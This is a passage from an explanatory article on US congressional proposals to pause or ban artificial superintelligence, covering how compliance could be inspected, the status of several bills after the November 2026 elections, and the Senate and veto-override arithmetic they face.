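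All these limits depend on someone being able to check that companies obey them. An inspector can see that a data centre is using 140 megawatts, but can't tell from outside whether its chips are training a model or serving customers. Company records and on-site evaluators could show which it is. Thezvi doubts that written risk assessments would help much, because he can't see how to specify one that a reluctant company couldn't manipulate.

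Simple limits are easier to check. An evaluator enforcing a complete ban on large training runs would only have to find one to prove a violation, while a waiting period with an exception for safety research would require the evaluator to judge the purpose of hundreds of small projects. Checking is even harder between countries, since neither the United States nor China is likely to welcome the other's inspectors into its best laboratories. Representative Ro Khanna has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections".

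### The bills after the November elections

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The Sanders and Casar bill was in committee in both chambers. Its supporters included current and former staff of AI companies. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

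The elections on 3 November improved those odds. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Democrats to put a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of their agenda. But any bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

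The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, began with bipartisan support. Lau and colleagues describe a Politico report that Democratic Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting it to include audit and disclosure requirements for recursive self-improvement. The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. That could produce a stricter bill that is less likely to pass.

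Lieu plans to promote the AI Kill Switch Act in the new Congress. Khanna plans a Human Control Over AI Act, which would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Anthropic's draft was still private in early November. Some campaigners want less than a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

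Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans even if every Democrat voted in favor. A bill would then need the president's signature. Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, an override would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. That is conceivable for a narrow emergency power but very unlikely for the ban. Trump's term lasts until January 2029.

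Other governments seem unlikely to act first. Britain has not banned superintelligence, and in September 2026 all G20 members, including China, endorsed principles that advise against creating new regulators specifically for AI, according to Forkast.

Supporters of a binding limit in the United States could try to attach one to a bill that the president needs. Congress overrode only one of Trump's first-term vetoes, his veto of the annual defence bill, in January 2021.
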